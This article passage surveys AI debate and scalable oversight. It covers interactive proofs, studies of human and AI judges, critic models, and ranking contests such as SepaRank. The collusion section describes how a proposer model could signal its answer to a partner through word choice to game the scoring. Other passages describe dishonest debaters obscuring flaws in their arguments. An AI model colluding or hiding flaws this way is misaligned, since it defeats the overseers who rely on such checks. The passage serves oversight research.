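With only four cases, adding them up would have been easier. With 100 variables there are 2^100 cases, about 10^30, but the judge needs only 100 rounds and one direct calculation. The judge can keep the chance of being fooled tiny by choosing random numbers from a larger range.

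In 1990, Adi Shamir built on a method developed by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that interactive proofs can settle. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

PSPACE includes everything in NP and probably much more. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make, so there may be no short proof to read. Shamir proved that a judge with limited time could still confirm the answer by questioning a strong enough prover.

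However, the judge needs a precise claim and a final calculation that it can do itself. No known formula turns "this policy will reduce poverty" into such a claim.

### Adding an opponent

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which one is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

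For example, if two AI systems disagree about who can force a win from a Hex position, they can play it out, each taking the side it says will win. With perfect play, the system that is right wins, and the judge only has to look at the final board. Irving and colleagues showed that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. In a small experiment, their program for identifying handwritten digits from six pixels was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

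Real systems can't play perfectly, and an honest debater may need far more computing power than it has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against a dishonest one with vastly more.

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute between two AI systems by checking a single step of their work. Suppose the systems run the same million-step calculation from the same numbers but report different results. The judge asks both for their result halfway through. If those results match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if they differ, it began in the first. Halving the range about 20 times leaves one disputed step, which the judge can check.

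Many arguments can't be narrowed down like this. A dishonest system might structure a long argument so that even an equally capable opponent can't locate its flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another form of debate to reduce it.

### Whether debate helps real judges

Recent experiments give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned one AI adviser that defended an assigned answer,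 their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the final accuracy was still low. The percentages seem to correspond to 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Getting 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

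Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% had a p-value of 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of this.

Debate helped some AI judges and may have hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger AI panels didn't reliably help. In panels of similar judges, those who started in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in diverse panels.

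*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer. In the debates, a second copy of that model, the critic, also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

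| Task | Debaters | Weaker judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the bigger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

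When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can test that input. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

These results suggest that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger critic, but not that it can judge every system, however strong. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Engels and colleagues studied four kinds of oversight, including debate. In all four, the overseers succeeded less often as the system they were checking grew stronger.

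### Shared blind spots and collusion

Adding critics helps only if they make different mistakes, as with panels of human experts. If every model learned the same misconception from the same books and websites, adding more such models will not remove the resulting errors.

AI judges can make this worse. Mahran cites research in which judges gave higher scores to systems whose mistakes resembled their own. A system that no longer held a common misconception might then lose to one that still shared it with the judge.

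Systems could also collude. In SepaRank, a proposer could ask whether it is thinking of an even number and signal the committed answer to a partner through its choice of words. If the partner reports 1 and is right while four other solvers report 0.5, the partner receives no penalty and the others each receive a penalty of 0.25. The proposer earns 0.16 for a question that would otherwise have earned nothing.

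Han and colleagues didn't report collusion of this kind. But a company might enter several versions of one model, and they could settle on the same signal without any contact. Organisers could reduce the risk by allowing each developer only one entry and having an outsider reword the questions, although the outsider would have to understand a question well enough to preserve its meaning.

### Subjects without a short witness

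Marro and colleagues' method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where one counterexample can prove that an answer is wrong. Many other subjects lack such evidence. For example, no single sentence from either book can disprove a claim that one novel is better than another.

Disputes about history and politics are hard to judge because an essay on the causes of a war, like a campaign message, can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. A critic can point to the omission, but the judge then has to decide how much it matters, which may require knowing most of the history. A system may therefore win the dispute by being more persuasive rather than by being right.

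A forecast has no witness until the outcome is known, so until then critics can only attack the reasoning behind it.

### Giving humanity a place in the ranking

Neither trial included human contestants. Each trial's ratings compare its models only with each other, so even a huge lead wouldn't show that a system was ahead of humanity. If all eight of Marro and colleagues' models improved equally at answering, finding errors and writing harder questions, their ratings could stay the same.

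To put people on that scale, human teams would have to write questions, answer the models' questions and look for errors in the models' answers. At one question per day, one team would need about a year and a half of working days to answer all 352 questions in the mathematics trial. Several teams could divide the work, but the organisers would have to recruit specialists in all 44 areas to approach humanity's best performance.

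SepaRank would be easier for people to join, because a solver only has to report a probability. Thousands of people could research a question, discuss it and submit a single estimate. The organisers could use the program version and count the program's real output as the answer, so people wouldn't have to guess whether the proposer was lying. They could also let the human group write its own programs, including ones designed to exploit the AI systems' weaknesses.

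The human group would need enough time, and the rules would have to specify whether it could run the programs. If it could, most questions would be trivial. In the 2026 trial, each program had to finish within two seconds of processor time, and the models had no tools for running it.
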